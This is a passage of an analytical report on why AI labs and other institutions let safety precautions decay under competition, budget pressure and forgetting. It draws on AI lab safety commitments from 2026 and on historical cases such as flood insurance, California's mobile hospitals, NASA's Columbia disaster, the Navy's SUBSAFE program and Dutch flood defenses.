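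According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" promises to pause unilaterally as they approached a danger threshold, and some had made those promises depend on what competitors did. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on July 7 that a new outside review had found companies backing away from safety protocols. That review was almost certainly the same index, because *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) said two days later that the institute had released the index that week. The index and the Here & Now story therefore count as one piece of evidence.

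The index is better evidence of weaker wording than of weaker practice. Ten of its indicators concern what companies share with the public. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which could have lowered some grades even if the companies hadn't changed. Some practices had improved. OpenAI's overall grade fell, but it ranked first for risk assessment because of its broader tests and its work with outside testers. The experts considered no evidence from after June 3, so the grades don't reflect OpenAI's halts or its wider monitoring.

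There is less evidence that competition has weakened safety practices than that it has weakened the wording of commitments. Tan cites the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team as a sign of racing, but the dispute over Altman's firing may have hurt the team as much as competition did. Weaker wording still matters because it removes a standard that employees and outsiders could have cited to defend a precaution when it became expensive.

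### Reasons a lab might hold out

OpenAI halted important training twice in 2026 without any agreement from its rivals. The two-lab example can't explain these halts, which also count against Tan's prediction that a limited disaster wouldn't slow the race. But a short halt puts a lab only slightly behind its rivals. In Gan's model, an 11-day delay lowers a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to 32.7%, whereas a six-month delay lowers it to 24%.

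Judging by the model, Kaplan was also too pessimistic when he said that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training alone. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research almost to zero, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that a common rule would achieve. About 14 of those 18 points come from removing the lab's own contribution to the danger, and the other 4 from its rivals easing off a little. But the lab's own chance of the prize falls from one in three to about 1%.

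Labs also have commercial reasons to be careful. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a market in which developers share sales in proportion to their speed, but a developer loses all its sales if customers find out that it ignored safety. Suppose ignoring safety makes a lab 1.5 times as fast, raising its market share from 50% to 60%. The risk is worth taking only if the chance of exposure is below about 17%. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz says he thinks all the labs invest far too little in alignment even by selfish standards, and that investing more would bring them more customers. If he is right, some of the underinvestment that looks like a result of competitive pressure is due to bad business judgment.

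Real customers seem more forgiving than those in the 2020 model, since demand for Astra still exceeded what OpenAI's chips could serve after the Hugging Face break-in. Buyers may punish a lab whose product fails them, but they can't see whether it has cut its reserved compute or stopped monitoring a model it never sells.

Some lab leaders also say they can't fall behind because a careful lab needs to be at the frontier to influence other labs' safety. Tan attributes this view to Amodei and shows how it can speed up a race. In the earlier example, suppose a lab thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. It then expects going first to avoid a tenth of a $1 trillion loss, or $100 billion. That is more than the $40 billion cost of deploying, so the lab would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Greater fear of a disaster would give it more reason to hurry.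 Its rival may also believe that its own system is the safer one, although at most one of them can be right.

Labs do influence each other's safety policies. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that some of its criteria drew on Meta's. But labs can also follow each other in weakening their commitments, as they may have done with their promises to pause. The argument for staying at the frontier would be more convincing if a lab said in advance what it hoped to achieve with its influence, and what failure would persuade it to stop racing.

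### The call to slow down together

Many people at the labs say openly that they can't solve this problem alone. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28, 2026, says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don’t want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

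By August 2, the statement had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). On the first evening, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, according to a count reprinted by Mowshowitz that uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. The signers were a small minority, but they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement, while xAI was absent.

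The wording was mild enough for people with different views to sign. One OpenAI researcher wrote that people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive, while another signer at the company opposed stopping. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, called the statement "softpedaling" because it didn't say plainly that AI might destroy civilization. In the two-lab example, the signers said they would prefer both labs to keep the precaution, but saying so doesn't change what either lab gains by dropping it. The Future of Life Institute makes a similar complaint about the companies' own June calls for restraint, which would take effect only if companies in several countries stopped at the same time. None of the companies offered to go first, and none defined what would start or end a pause.

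In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws urged the labs to work together on pacing without waiting for Washington. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a joint body to test models before release. Such a body could make precautions easier to compare, but testing finished models wouldn't by itself limit how fast labs train new ones.

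In mid-September, two days after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down, President Trump rejected the idea and told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (NPR, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump's main reason was competition with China, and that Congress was too divided to act. The government therefore faces its own version of the two-lab problem, with China as the other lab. It also has a lot of money at stake at home, since Axios estimated in July that about 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI.

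The White House accord that followed two weeks later set no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it would leave each lab with as much to gain from racing as before, although its audits might lower the risk in other ways.

But the administration has been willing to delay particular models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. Officials published few rules for these decisions. They also restricted access to finished models but not research on the next ones, so a lab could keep racing while it waited for permission to sell.

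## Why do precautions decay even without a rival?

Many homeowners who buy flood insurance cancel it within a few years, even though a few dry years don't make the next flood less likely. They aren't responding to competition, since their neighbors gain nothing when they cancel. Researchers have records of millions of these policies, so flood insurance is a good case for studying what happens to a precaution without competition.

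### Households that insure and then stop

Most flood insurance for American homes comes from a federal program that sells one-year policies. Using the program's whole portfolio from 2001 to 2009, Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012) found in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* that new customers stayed for a median of between two and four years.

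| Year of purchase | New policies | Still in force after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 841,000 | 73% | 49% | 39% | 29% |
| 2004 | 986,000 | 78% | 65% | 55% | 38% |
| 2006 | 1,299,000 | 73% | 59% | 48% | After the study ended |

Some of these people had moved, which ends a policy. But the median American had lived in the same home for five or six years, so moving explains only part of the loss. The 2006 group includes many people who bought insurance because of Hurricane Katrina the year before. The number of policies rose by 14.3% in 2006, compared with at most 4% in the other years, but more than half of the new customers no longer had their policies three years later.

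Kunreuther told a conference that many owners cancel their flood insurance after several years without a claim, according to Carrier Management (2013). A small claim seems to have the opposite effect. Customers who filed one in their first year kept their insurance longer than those who filed none. Customers with very large claims left sooner, perhaps because their homes were ruined or because they thought another flood wasn't due for years.

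The study found that people in high-risk areas dropped their policies about as fast as everyone else, but figures from Resources suggest a difference over a longer period. High-risk areas accounted for about half of the policies bought in 2012, compared with 72% of those that had lasted more than ten years. Many owners in these areas have mortgages that require insurance, so the difference may reflect that requirement more than the owners' caution.

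Gallagher (2014) found in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* that flood insurance purchases jump the year after a flood, then fall steadily back to their old level. He compared purchases before and after large floods in communities hit between 1990 and 2007, allowing for trends in each state. The number of policies per person rose 9% at its peak, and after nine years he could no longer detect any effect. The price hardly changed, because the insurance program doesn't charge people more for having been flooded. Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one bought about 3% more insurance, wherever in that market they were.

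### Voters who reward the rescue

Governments face a similar problem, because voters decide whether to keep the people who paid for a precaution. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defenses and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on the party's vote. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

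Each dollar of preparedness spending prevented an estimated $7 of damage in the next election cycle alone. A 1% increase in that spending, or $6.7 million, was associated with a fall in damage of about 0.1%, or $49 million. Including the benefits in later cycles, with allowance for interest and wear, raises the estimate to about $15 per dollar. These figures are rough. The margin of error on the $7 estimate runs from about $1.60 to $13, and the calculation applies the saving to damage everywhere, although only about a third of the county records show any preparedness spending. The next dollar would also probably prevent less damage than the average one.

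Voters didn't reward preparedness projects even when they started and finished within one presidential term, so the problem doesn't seem to be only that one president pays for a levee and a successor gets the credit. Especially large projects won no votes either. Voters did reward relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris, which suggests that people respond to money they receive themselves. Too little preparedness money went to individuals to show whether voters would have rewarded that too.

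A brief from the 2035 Initiative, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Both findings could be right if voters like the idea but rarely learn which politician paid for it. Their interest can also fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repairing the levees and pumps among their top two rebuilding priorities, according to polls that Healy and Malhotra cite. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but probably not enough to explain the drop.

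### Small samples and poor judgment

Maintaining a precaution means accepting a certain loss in exchange for protection against a larger, uncertain one. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* describes protective decisions in general this way. Psychologists have studied this choice in the laboratory and found that what people choose depends on how they learn the odds.

In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and colleagues (2004) offered people a choice between losing 3 for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had to learn the odds by drawing as many sample outcomes as they liked before choosing. The second group behaved as if the large loss was less likely than it was.

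Part of the reason is that people typically drew only about seven outcomes from each option, and seven draws have a 48% chance of never including a loss that occurs one time in ten. Fox and Hadar reanalyzed the results in 2006 and argued that these small samples explained most of the gap, because people's choices were reasonable given what they had seen.

But small samples can't be the whole explanation. Barron and Erev (2003), in *Small Feedback-Based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-Based Decisions*, had people make the same choice hundreds of times and see an outcome after each one. The rare outcomes came up many times, yet people still gave them too little weight. In 2009, Ungemach, Chater and Stewart had people draw samples that matched the true odds exactly, and the gap shrank but didn't disappear. One likely reason is that people rely on the last few outcomes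 they remember, which usually don't include the rare one.

Even someone with a perfect memory has little experience of a danger that comes once in decades. If the hazard rate is 2% a year, about 90 of every 100 managers with five years in the job will have seen no disaster. The other ten or so may think disasters far more common than they are. The experience of all 100 is accurate on average, but one manager or a committee majority usually sets the budget, so in most years the people deciding will have seen no disaster.

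Homeowners could judge their flood risk more accurately, because they have flood maps and decades of records. Gallagher tested whether they use this information. If homeowners gave every flood in the past 50 years equal weight, a new flood should have caused a smaller rise in insurance coverage than Gallagher found, and a slower decline afterward. A model in which they give older floods less weight fits the data better.

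This rise and fall in purchases could also occur without anyone forgetting past floods, if new residents count only the floods since they arrived. On average, about 5.5% of a county's population had moved in during the past year. The evidence is mixed. Purchases fell back faster in communities with growing populations, but counties where more people moved in didn't clearly differ from the rest.

### How an organization drifts toward an accident

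A company's precautions can weaken without anyone deciding to cut them. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three edges. The company goes broke beyond the first, the staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third.

Managers look for savings and staff look for easier methods. Both pressures tend to move work closer to the limit of safe operation, even if no one intends this. People constantly try small changes and keep the ones that save money or effort. They quickly find out if a change costs too much or tires them out, but a change that makes an accident slightly more likely usually has no visible effect. Safety campaigns push the other way, but people can only keep a margin from where they believe the safety limit is.

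Rasmussen's main example is the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The crew had left harbor with the bow doors open, but Rasmussen traces the accident to choices in several organizations. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, trucks carried excess loads, the ferry sometimes took too many passengers, and operations managers put the crew under time pressure. The people making these choices were each trying to do their own job efficiently, and none could see their combined effect.

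Suppose a lab has three independent safeguards, each run by a different team and each missing one attack in ten. One attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If each team lets its safeguard weaken until it misses two in ten, eight in 1,000 get through. Each team may find its doubled failure rate tolerable because two other safeguards are in place, but the overall risk is eight times as high.

Rasmussen's evidence comes largely from accidents, including the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl. Investigators who work backward from a disaster will nearly always find shortcuts, because people rarely follow written procedures exactly. Rasmussen makes this point about accident reports that blame human error, but it also limits his own theory. Companies that drifted for years without an accident don't appear in court reports, so his cases show how drift can happen but not how often it ends in disaster.

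### Why prevention earns so little credit

Safeguards decay more easily when the people who maintain them could be producing something instead. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains how this works, drawing on more than a dozen case studies of companies.

A team can spend its time on output or on upkeep, which includes maintenance, training and fixing the causes of faults. When it falls behind, it can catch up by skipping upkeep. Output rises at once, but equipment and skills deteriorate gradually, so for a while the shortcut seems to do no harm. Then faults increase and the team falls behind again. It now has even less time for upkeep, so it takes more shortcuts. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

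Suppose a team works 40 hours a week and spends eight of them on upkeep. If it stops the upkeep, it immediately gets 25% more done. If its productivity then falls by 2% a month, its output will stay above the original level for about 11 months. A manager who changes jobs within the year leaves with a record of higher output, and the team drops below its original level under the next manager.

Managers can also learn the wrong lesson from the grace period. In one of the paper's examples, a manager demands six more hours of useful work a week from each worker. They find two by taking fewer breaks and four by quietly dropping upkeep. The manager sees six extra hours, concludes that the staff had been slacking, and asks for more next time. Meanwhile, the company promotes people who rescue failing projects. Over the years, people who are good at emergencies become its senior managers, and they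 tend to promote others like themselves.

Some companies have escaped this decay. In the early 1990s, the chemical company Du Pont found that it was spending 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders while its plants ran less of the time. A team developed a game in which staff ran a simulated plant and saw that planned maintenance makes results worse before it makes them better. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the program, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants. The plants weren't assigned at random, so the program may not explain the whole difference. Company-wide job cuts later limited the program's expansion.

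An oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, used the same game. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but the average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. Pumps break often enough for everyone to see the improvement, which isn't true of rare accidents.

### How to tell learning from forgetting

Quiet years can justify some cuts, and the size and speed of a cut help to show whether they justify that one.

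Suppose a town has had two floods in 100 years and estimates its risk at 2% a year. If it floods the next year, the record is three in 101, so residents can reasonably raise their estimate to about 3%. After nine more dry years the estimate should be 2.7%, and it should take 49 dry years to get back to 2%. If residents are back at 2% after nine, the record justifies only about a quarter of the fall.

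A lab could test a proposed cut in a similar way. It would give the complete record, including near misses and incidents from before the current managers arrived, to someone with no stake in the decision. That person would estimate what the precaution is worth now, without seeing what the lab spends on it. If the estimate is at or above the running cost, the cut needs some other justification. Hiding the current budget matters because a lab may spend too much just after a scare, and returning to normal spending would then be a correction.

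By this test, some homeowners are right to cancel their flood insurance. Gallagher notes that most pay 30% to 40% more than their expected flood damage, which may be a bad deal for someone who could afford to rebuild. But the cut in federal preparedness spending probably fails the test. Excluding firefighting grants, that spending fell from $1.59 a person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 one. Healy and Malhotra attribute the drop to a shift in priorities toward terrorism, so officials may have remembered floods but had something more urgent to pay for.

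The test can't separate the effects of forgetting from those of pressure, although the two need different remedies. Reviewing old incidents may help people who have forgotten them, but not a manager who knows the risk and still has to find chips for customers by Friday.

### What carries over to AI labs

AI labs get feedback much faster than homeowners do. Their monitors raise alerts constantly, and by August 2026 every major lab had disclosed recent cyber incidents. This feedback should slow the forgetting, just as a small claim seems to keep people insured. But participants in Barron and Erev's experiments got feedback within seconds and still gave too little weight to rare outcomes. Lab staff who contain a hundred break-ins will learn a lot about the kind they can contain, but they may also conclude that incidents usually end well, which would mislead them if the next one is of a different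 kind.

Many people at the labs believe in the danger before seeing any disaster, as the 1,300 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" suggest. They know it mainly from descriptions, and in the experiments, people who read the odds took rare losses more seriously. This sets the labs apart from most companies and may be their best protection against decay. But Gallagher found that homeowners made little use of floods from many years earlier, even though they too had descriptions, in official risk maps that summarized the information.

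Turnover may be a bigger problem at a lab than in a flooded town. If a lab doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, then two years after an incident, three quarters of its employees will have joined too late to experience it, though they may have read the report.

Rasmussen's account probably fits AI labs better than it fits a ferry company, because a lab's accident boundary moves closer as its models improve. A lab that keeps the same safeguards becomes less safe even if nobody takes a shortcut, whereas a ferry that sails with the same load and crew will be about as safe next year as it is now.

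The voter studies apply more to governments. In those studies, presidents won no votes for preparedness or for relief that was shared rather than paid to individuals. A public institute that tests AI models also provides a shared benefit, so a minister who protects its budget should expect little credit from voters at the next election.

The labs don't publish monthly figures for safety spending, so it is still unknown whether that spending rises and fades like flood insurance coverage. OpenAI would be a good case to study because it greatly expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. If that monitoring shrinks after a quiet year or two while its models keep getting more capable, forgetting or pressure would be a more likely explanation than learning.

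## Which earlier precautions were dropped, which lasted, and why?

In 2006, California bought a large medical reserve because its officials feared a bird flu pandemic. Five years later, it stopped paying to keep part of that reserve ready. Finland prepared for the same kind of danger and kept its stocks. Comparing cases like these can't prove why one precaution lasted and another didn't, but budget records, audits and inquiries do establish who made the decisions, how much money was involved and how the danger developed afterwards.

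### California's mobile hospitals

Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger first proposed spending a one-time $400 million on ventilators, masks, antiviral drugs and tent hospitals. The legislature's budget analyst questioned the plan, according to California Healthline's *State Analyst Questions Emergency Preparedness Proposal*. The state eventually spent about $200 million. Good Morning America, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that it got 50 million masks, 2,400 portable breathing machines and three mobile hospitals with 200 beds each.

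The hospitals cost $18.3 million to buy and about $1.7 million a year to keep ready. With that upkeep, a crew could set one up in less than three days, according to the Sacramento Bee's *CA's mobile hospitals losing funding, time* (2012). Without it, technicians would first have to test and recalibrate the equipment and replace old medicines. State Assembly member Bonnie Lowenthal warned in the Los Angeles Times' *Save California’s ‘hospitals in a box’* (2011) that this would make the hospitals almost useless in a disaster.

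Governor Jerry Brown removed the money for the hospitals' upkeep in his 2011–12 budget, and legislators from both parties agreed. The State of California's *Emergency Medical Services Authority* (2011), the budget record of the agency in charge, lists the saving as $1.727 million. That was about 1/15,000 of the state's deficit, which was $26 billion at the time according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Lance Williams details California's loss of COVID-19 medical supplies*. But the sum was large for the agency, equal to about 60% of the $2.8 million it had received from the state's general fund for its own operations the year before, so few other cuts could have saved it as much.

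The reserve then lapsed over two years. Lawmakers let the state spend $1.3 million left over from 2006 on storing and maintaining the stockpile and hospitals until June 2013, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Final Action Report*. In March 2013, the agency's director told senators there was no plan for the following year. The Idyllwild Town Crier's *State stores emergency mobile hospitals no funds available* (2013) reported that the agency had already removed the only mobile hospital in Southern California to save money. A bill to spend $2 million on making the hospitals usable passed the Assembly but stalled in the Senate's budget committee, as one of its authors recalled in CalMatters' *California needs to make critical investments now in emergency preparedness* (2020).

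When Covid came, California released 21 million masks, some past their expiry date, according to KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu, Officials Keep Close Eye*. Hospitals were rationing masks by then. The state has since built its preparations back up. It requires hospitals to hold three months of their own supplies, and its emergency medical agency needs more than 200,000 square feet of storage, up from 10,000 before the pandemic (ASPR TRACIE, *Augmenting rural hospital capacity in California*).

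The evidence on whether the 2011 cut was a mistake is mixed. Maintaining the three mobile hospitals for nine more years would have cost about $15.5 million. CBS News reported that California spent more than that, $21.6 million, on a single emergency site that treated 64 patients during the pandemic. But the mobile hospitals might also have been half empty, even if well maintained. The Associated Press' *California learns costly pandemic lesson about hospitals* (2021) reports that the state spent nearly $200 million on extra care sites that helped little, because ordinary hospitals could expand much further than planners had expected.

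Masks were the more serious shortage, and the $1.7 million had never paid to replace them. Schwarzenegger's proposal included $50 million for masks. If masks last five years, replacing that stock as it expired would cost about $10 million a year, unless hospitals used the older masks first. Staying prepared would therefore cost several times the $1.7 million that some people cite as the whole price.

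### Finland's levy and its failed mask purchases

Finland built up stocks of food, fuel, and medical and military equipment during the Cold War and, according to the ANU National Security College's *Could Australia learn about preparedness from Finland*, "never stopped". Its National Emergency Supply Agency paid for them from a fund outside the ordinary state budget, which received a small levy on energy. The agency's *Finances* lists revenue of €222.8 million for 2022 and a balance sheet of €2.3 billion, the latter worth roughly €400 per resident. California's $200 million came to about $5 per resident. Most of the Finnish stock had nothing to do with pandemics, so the gap in medical supplies was much smaller.

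Nobody had drawn on the Finnish fund's medical stock before 2020, according to the Library of Congress (2020). The stock had lasted for decades without being used, while California's hospitals lasted less than six years. The most likely reason is that the fund was paid for by a levy and not from the budget, so a finance minister who wanted a smaller deficit had little to gain from closing it.

Finland's health ministry opened the stock on March 23, 2020, and the masks gave it time to order more, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Finland ökar sin materialberedskap*. Finland had expired equipment as well. A state research center had tested some of it in February, and the ministry said the goods were still in good condition (Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *The Finnish State will ensure the sufficiency of protective equipment*).

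Finland's attempt to order more masks went badly. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Huoltovarmuuskeskuksen hallituksen selvitys työ- ja elinkeinoministeriölle koskien suojainvälinehankintoja* (2020), a report by the agency's board to the economy ministry, covers two mask contracts worth €10.3 million, of which the agency had already paid €7.6 million. One supplier had delivered a third of its order, and those masks were usable in care homes but didn't meet hospital standards. The agency moved to cancel the other contract after the payment was frozen on suspicion of money laundering, but the supplier disputed the cancellation. Prosecutors later dropped fraud charges over a €4.9 million mask deal, according to ScandAsia's *Finnish prosecutor drops charges against payday lender over failed Chinese mask deal*.

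The board hired the accounting firm KPMG to find out what had gone wrong. KPMG concluded that the agency had lacked the practical means to buy so much so quickly. Its managers had also broken procurement law, repeatedly departed from the agency's own rules and done too little to check the companies they were paying. The chief executive resigned on April 10.

The law also didn't directly require the agency to hold this equipment. The national pandemic plan expected hospitals and care providers to keep three to six months of normal supplies themselves, and ministers asked the agency to coordinate purchases for the whole country only on April 6. Finland had paid for decades to store goods, but not for anyone to practice buying more at short notice. RUSI's *Lessons from Coronavirus* treats this as a weak point in a country with an outstanding reputation for preparedness.

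Official verdicts on the whole system were more favorable. The National Audit Office of Finland found that the country had mostly kept essential supplies moving. The main exception was protective equipment in the early months. Demos Helsinki's *Towards more systemic crisis governance* (2026) also judged that Finland had managed the pandemic relatively well, but criticized how agencies shared information and authority.

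The fund has been less secure than its legal position suggests, and Finland's precaution has shrunk without a vote to cut it. According to the National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025), annual revenue from the levy has almost halved since the early 2000s after inflation, and it no longer covers the cost of stockpiling. Most of the €2.1 billion on the balance sheet consists of stored goods, which the agency can't easily turn into cash. The agency has also used the fund to pay for critical work that other parts of government failed to budget for, including salaries at the national cyber security center.

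Parliament has now partly fixed this. From April 2026, the levy is higher and falls mainly on electricity instead of fossil fuels, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* (2026). The rate on electricity rises from 0.013 to 0.085 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Oulun Energia's *The security of supply charge collected with the network service fee* (2026), so a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay €8.50 instead of €1.30. But the same law moved the agency's own running costs, about €25 million a year according to its *Funding*, into the ordinary budget. These costs, which include the staff who would have to do the buying in the next emergency, now compete with all other government spending.

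### The White House pandemic office

After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the US National Security Council set up a directorate for global health security and biodefense. In May 2018, the national security adviser, John Bolton, dissolved it as a separate unit. Its head left, and other staff moved to different directorates. The people involved still disagree about whether this was a cut to pandemic planning.

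Beth Cameron, who had run the office under President Obama, wrote in the Washington Post in March 2020 that closing it had slowed the federal response to Covid. Tim Morrison, who later led the directorate that took over its biodefense work, replied in the same newspaper a few days later that the merger had removed duplication and left the biodefense staff stronger. They agreed that the separate office no longer existed but disagreed about whether its work had suffered. The response to Covid can't show who was right, because many other things went wrong in early 2020.

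### NASA before Columbia

NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts on February 1, 2003. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing when the shuttle returned to the atmosphere.

NASA set up a safety office at its headquarters after the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing seven people. A second shuttle, Columbia, broke apart in 2003, also killing seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that the safety office had no direct authority over the shuttle program. Much of the money for safety staff came from the managers whose work they were supposed to check.

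Those managers had been short of money for years. The shuttle's budget, about $3 billion a year by then, had lost around 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. The board blamed the White House, Congress and NASA's own leaders for this. In 1995, a review led by the former flight director Christopher Kraft had called the shuttle a mature and reliable system and advised NASA to reduce its oversight. The advice was not obviously unreasonable, because the shuttle had flown safely for the seven years since flights resumed after the loss of Challenger.

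The board counted 4,222 components whose failure could destroy a shuttle and kill its crew. NASA had waived its own requirements for 3,233 of them, and it hadn't reviewed more than a third of those waivers in ten years. NASA's rules also prohibited the fuel tank from shedding foam, but it had done so on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. All but Columbia's last flight returned safely, and managers gradually came to treat foam damage as a repair job between flights. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit one of the booster rockets. NASA launched another shuttle the next month, before engineers had finished working out what to do about the problem.

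### What the Navy did differently

The Columbia board compared NASA with the US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE. The submarine Thresher had sunk on April 10, 1963, with 129 people on board. Navy investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, which disabled the electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. Shipyard inspectors had tested some of the joints with ultrasound and found about 14% of those below standard, but the submarine had gone to sea with the rest untested.

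SUBSAFE began that December. It covers the parts of a submarine that keep the water out and those that bring it back to the surface. For each part, the builder has to produce records proving that the material, workmanship and tests met the requirements. A signature from someone who believes the part is fine doesn't count. If a crew or shipyard later opens one of these systems, the Navy has to certify the work again before the submarine can dive without restrictions.

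The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Navy rarely waived the requirements of SUBSAFE, its submarine safety program, while NASA waived its own requirements more easily. A separate organization checked whether submarine managers complied, whereas the shuttle program controlled both its engineering and much of its safety work. The Navy used the loss of the submarine Thresher in training, and NASA had no comparable program for teaching new engineers about its accidents. The board also found SUBSAFE "relatively immune to budget pressures." Shuttle managers had to weigh safety against cost and schedule, but the Navy had people who were responsible for neither decide on safety requirements. The board recommended that NASA do the same, with a technical authority that headquarters would fund directly.

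SUBSAFE's cost is hard to state because the Navy pays for most of it as part of building and repairing each submarine. That may have protected it from cuts, since work such as keeping a submarine's pipe records has no budget line of its own. California's mobile hospitals did have one, so the governor could remove them by deleting it.

Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in October 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. It has lost none that SUBSAFE had certified. Many of the early losses involved primitive boats, so the fairer comparison is with the 18 years after the Second World War, when three sank. At that rate, the Navy would have lost about ten more by now. Better designs must account for some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

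The program has had its own lapses. In 1968, the submarine Scorpion sank with 99 people on board. The Navy had put off the boat's full SUBSAFE work because it was short of time and shipyard space. Nobody knows why Scorpion sank, so the missing work may have made no difference. In the mid-1980s, the Navy reviewed whether discipline had slipped and set up a new independent office for submarine safety and quality. Even so, the paperwork looked right from 1985 to 2017 while a metallurgist at a Tacoma foundry faked strength tests on steel for submarine hulls, as she admitted when she pleaded guilty in 2021.

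### New Orleans and the Netherlands

Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of New Orleans in September 1965, and within weeks Congress approved a ring of levees and floodwalls. The Army Corps of Engineers expected to finish them in about 13 years for $85 million. By 2005, the estimated cost had risen to $738 million and the expected completion date had slipped to 2015, according to Government Accountability Office testimony that September.

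The project depended on the money the president requested and Congress approved each year. Federal funding fell from $15–20 million a year in the 1990s to $5–7 million a year in the last three years before the flood. The federal government still owed about $70 million, which would have taken nearly 12 more years to pay at $6 million a year. The Corps said it could have used $20 million a year, which would have shortened that to three and a half years.

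Hurricane Katrina hit on August 29, 2005, and flooded about 80% of New Orleans. More than 1,000 people died in Louisiana. A task force set up by the Army Corps of Engineers called the city's defenses "a system in name only" and estimated that about two thirds of the floodwater came through breaches. Several floodwalls failed before the water reached the height they were designed to withstand.

The walls along the 17th Street and London Avenue canals were essentially complete, and they collapsed because engineers had misjudged the soil beneath them. More funding would have finished other parts of the ring sooner, but the design of these walls needed an outside check. In *Decision-Making Chronology for the Lake Pontchartrain and Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project* (2008), a history written for the Corps, Douglas Woolley and Leonard Shabman found that the Corps had also kept designing for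 the storm it chose in the 1960s, even after weather scientists revised their figures. It did so partly because reopening the plans could have meant more delay and a fresh approval from Congress.

The Netherlands had neglected its flood defenses too. The engineer Johan van Veen had warned since the 1930s that many dikes were too low, but the country put recovery from the war and other construction first. On the night of January 31, 1953, a North Sea storm broke through the dikes and killed 1,836 people. The government then spent more than four decades building dams, barriers and stronger dikes.

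The present Dutch arrangement, the Delta Programme, dates from a law that took effect in 2012. The law created a fund that now receives well over €1 billion a year and is budgeted more than a decade ahead. A commissioner proposes how to use the money, and the government must report to parliament every year. Since 2017, the law has also set a maximum yearly chance of flooding for each stretch of the main defenses, with stricter limits where a flood would kill more people. The bodies that manage the dikes must assess them against these standards every 12 years. These bodies include the water boards, which are older than the Dutch state, levy their own taxes, and pay half the cost of the national program to strengthen dikes.

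In December 2013, a storm raised the sea to near or above its 1953 level in some places but did little damage. The Netherlands still has to strengthen at least 1,500 kilometers of dikes by 2050 to meet its own standards, so the defenses the law requires are far from finished. The law also leaves gaps. In July 2021, floods in the southern province of Limburg caused hundreds of millions of euros of damage, mostly along small rivers outside the main flood-defense system.

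### What the lasting programs had in common

| Program | Source of money | Who could weaken it | Legal duty | Use in ordinary years | Disaster behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
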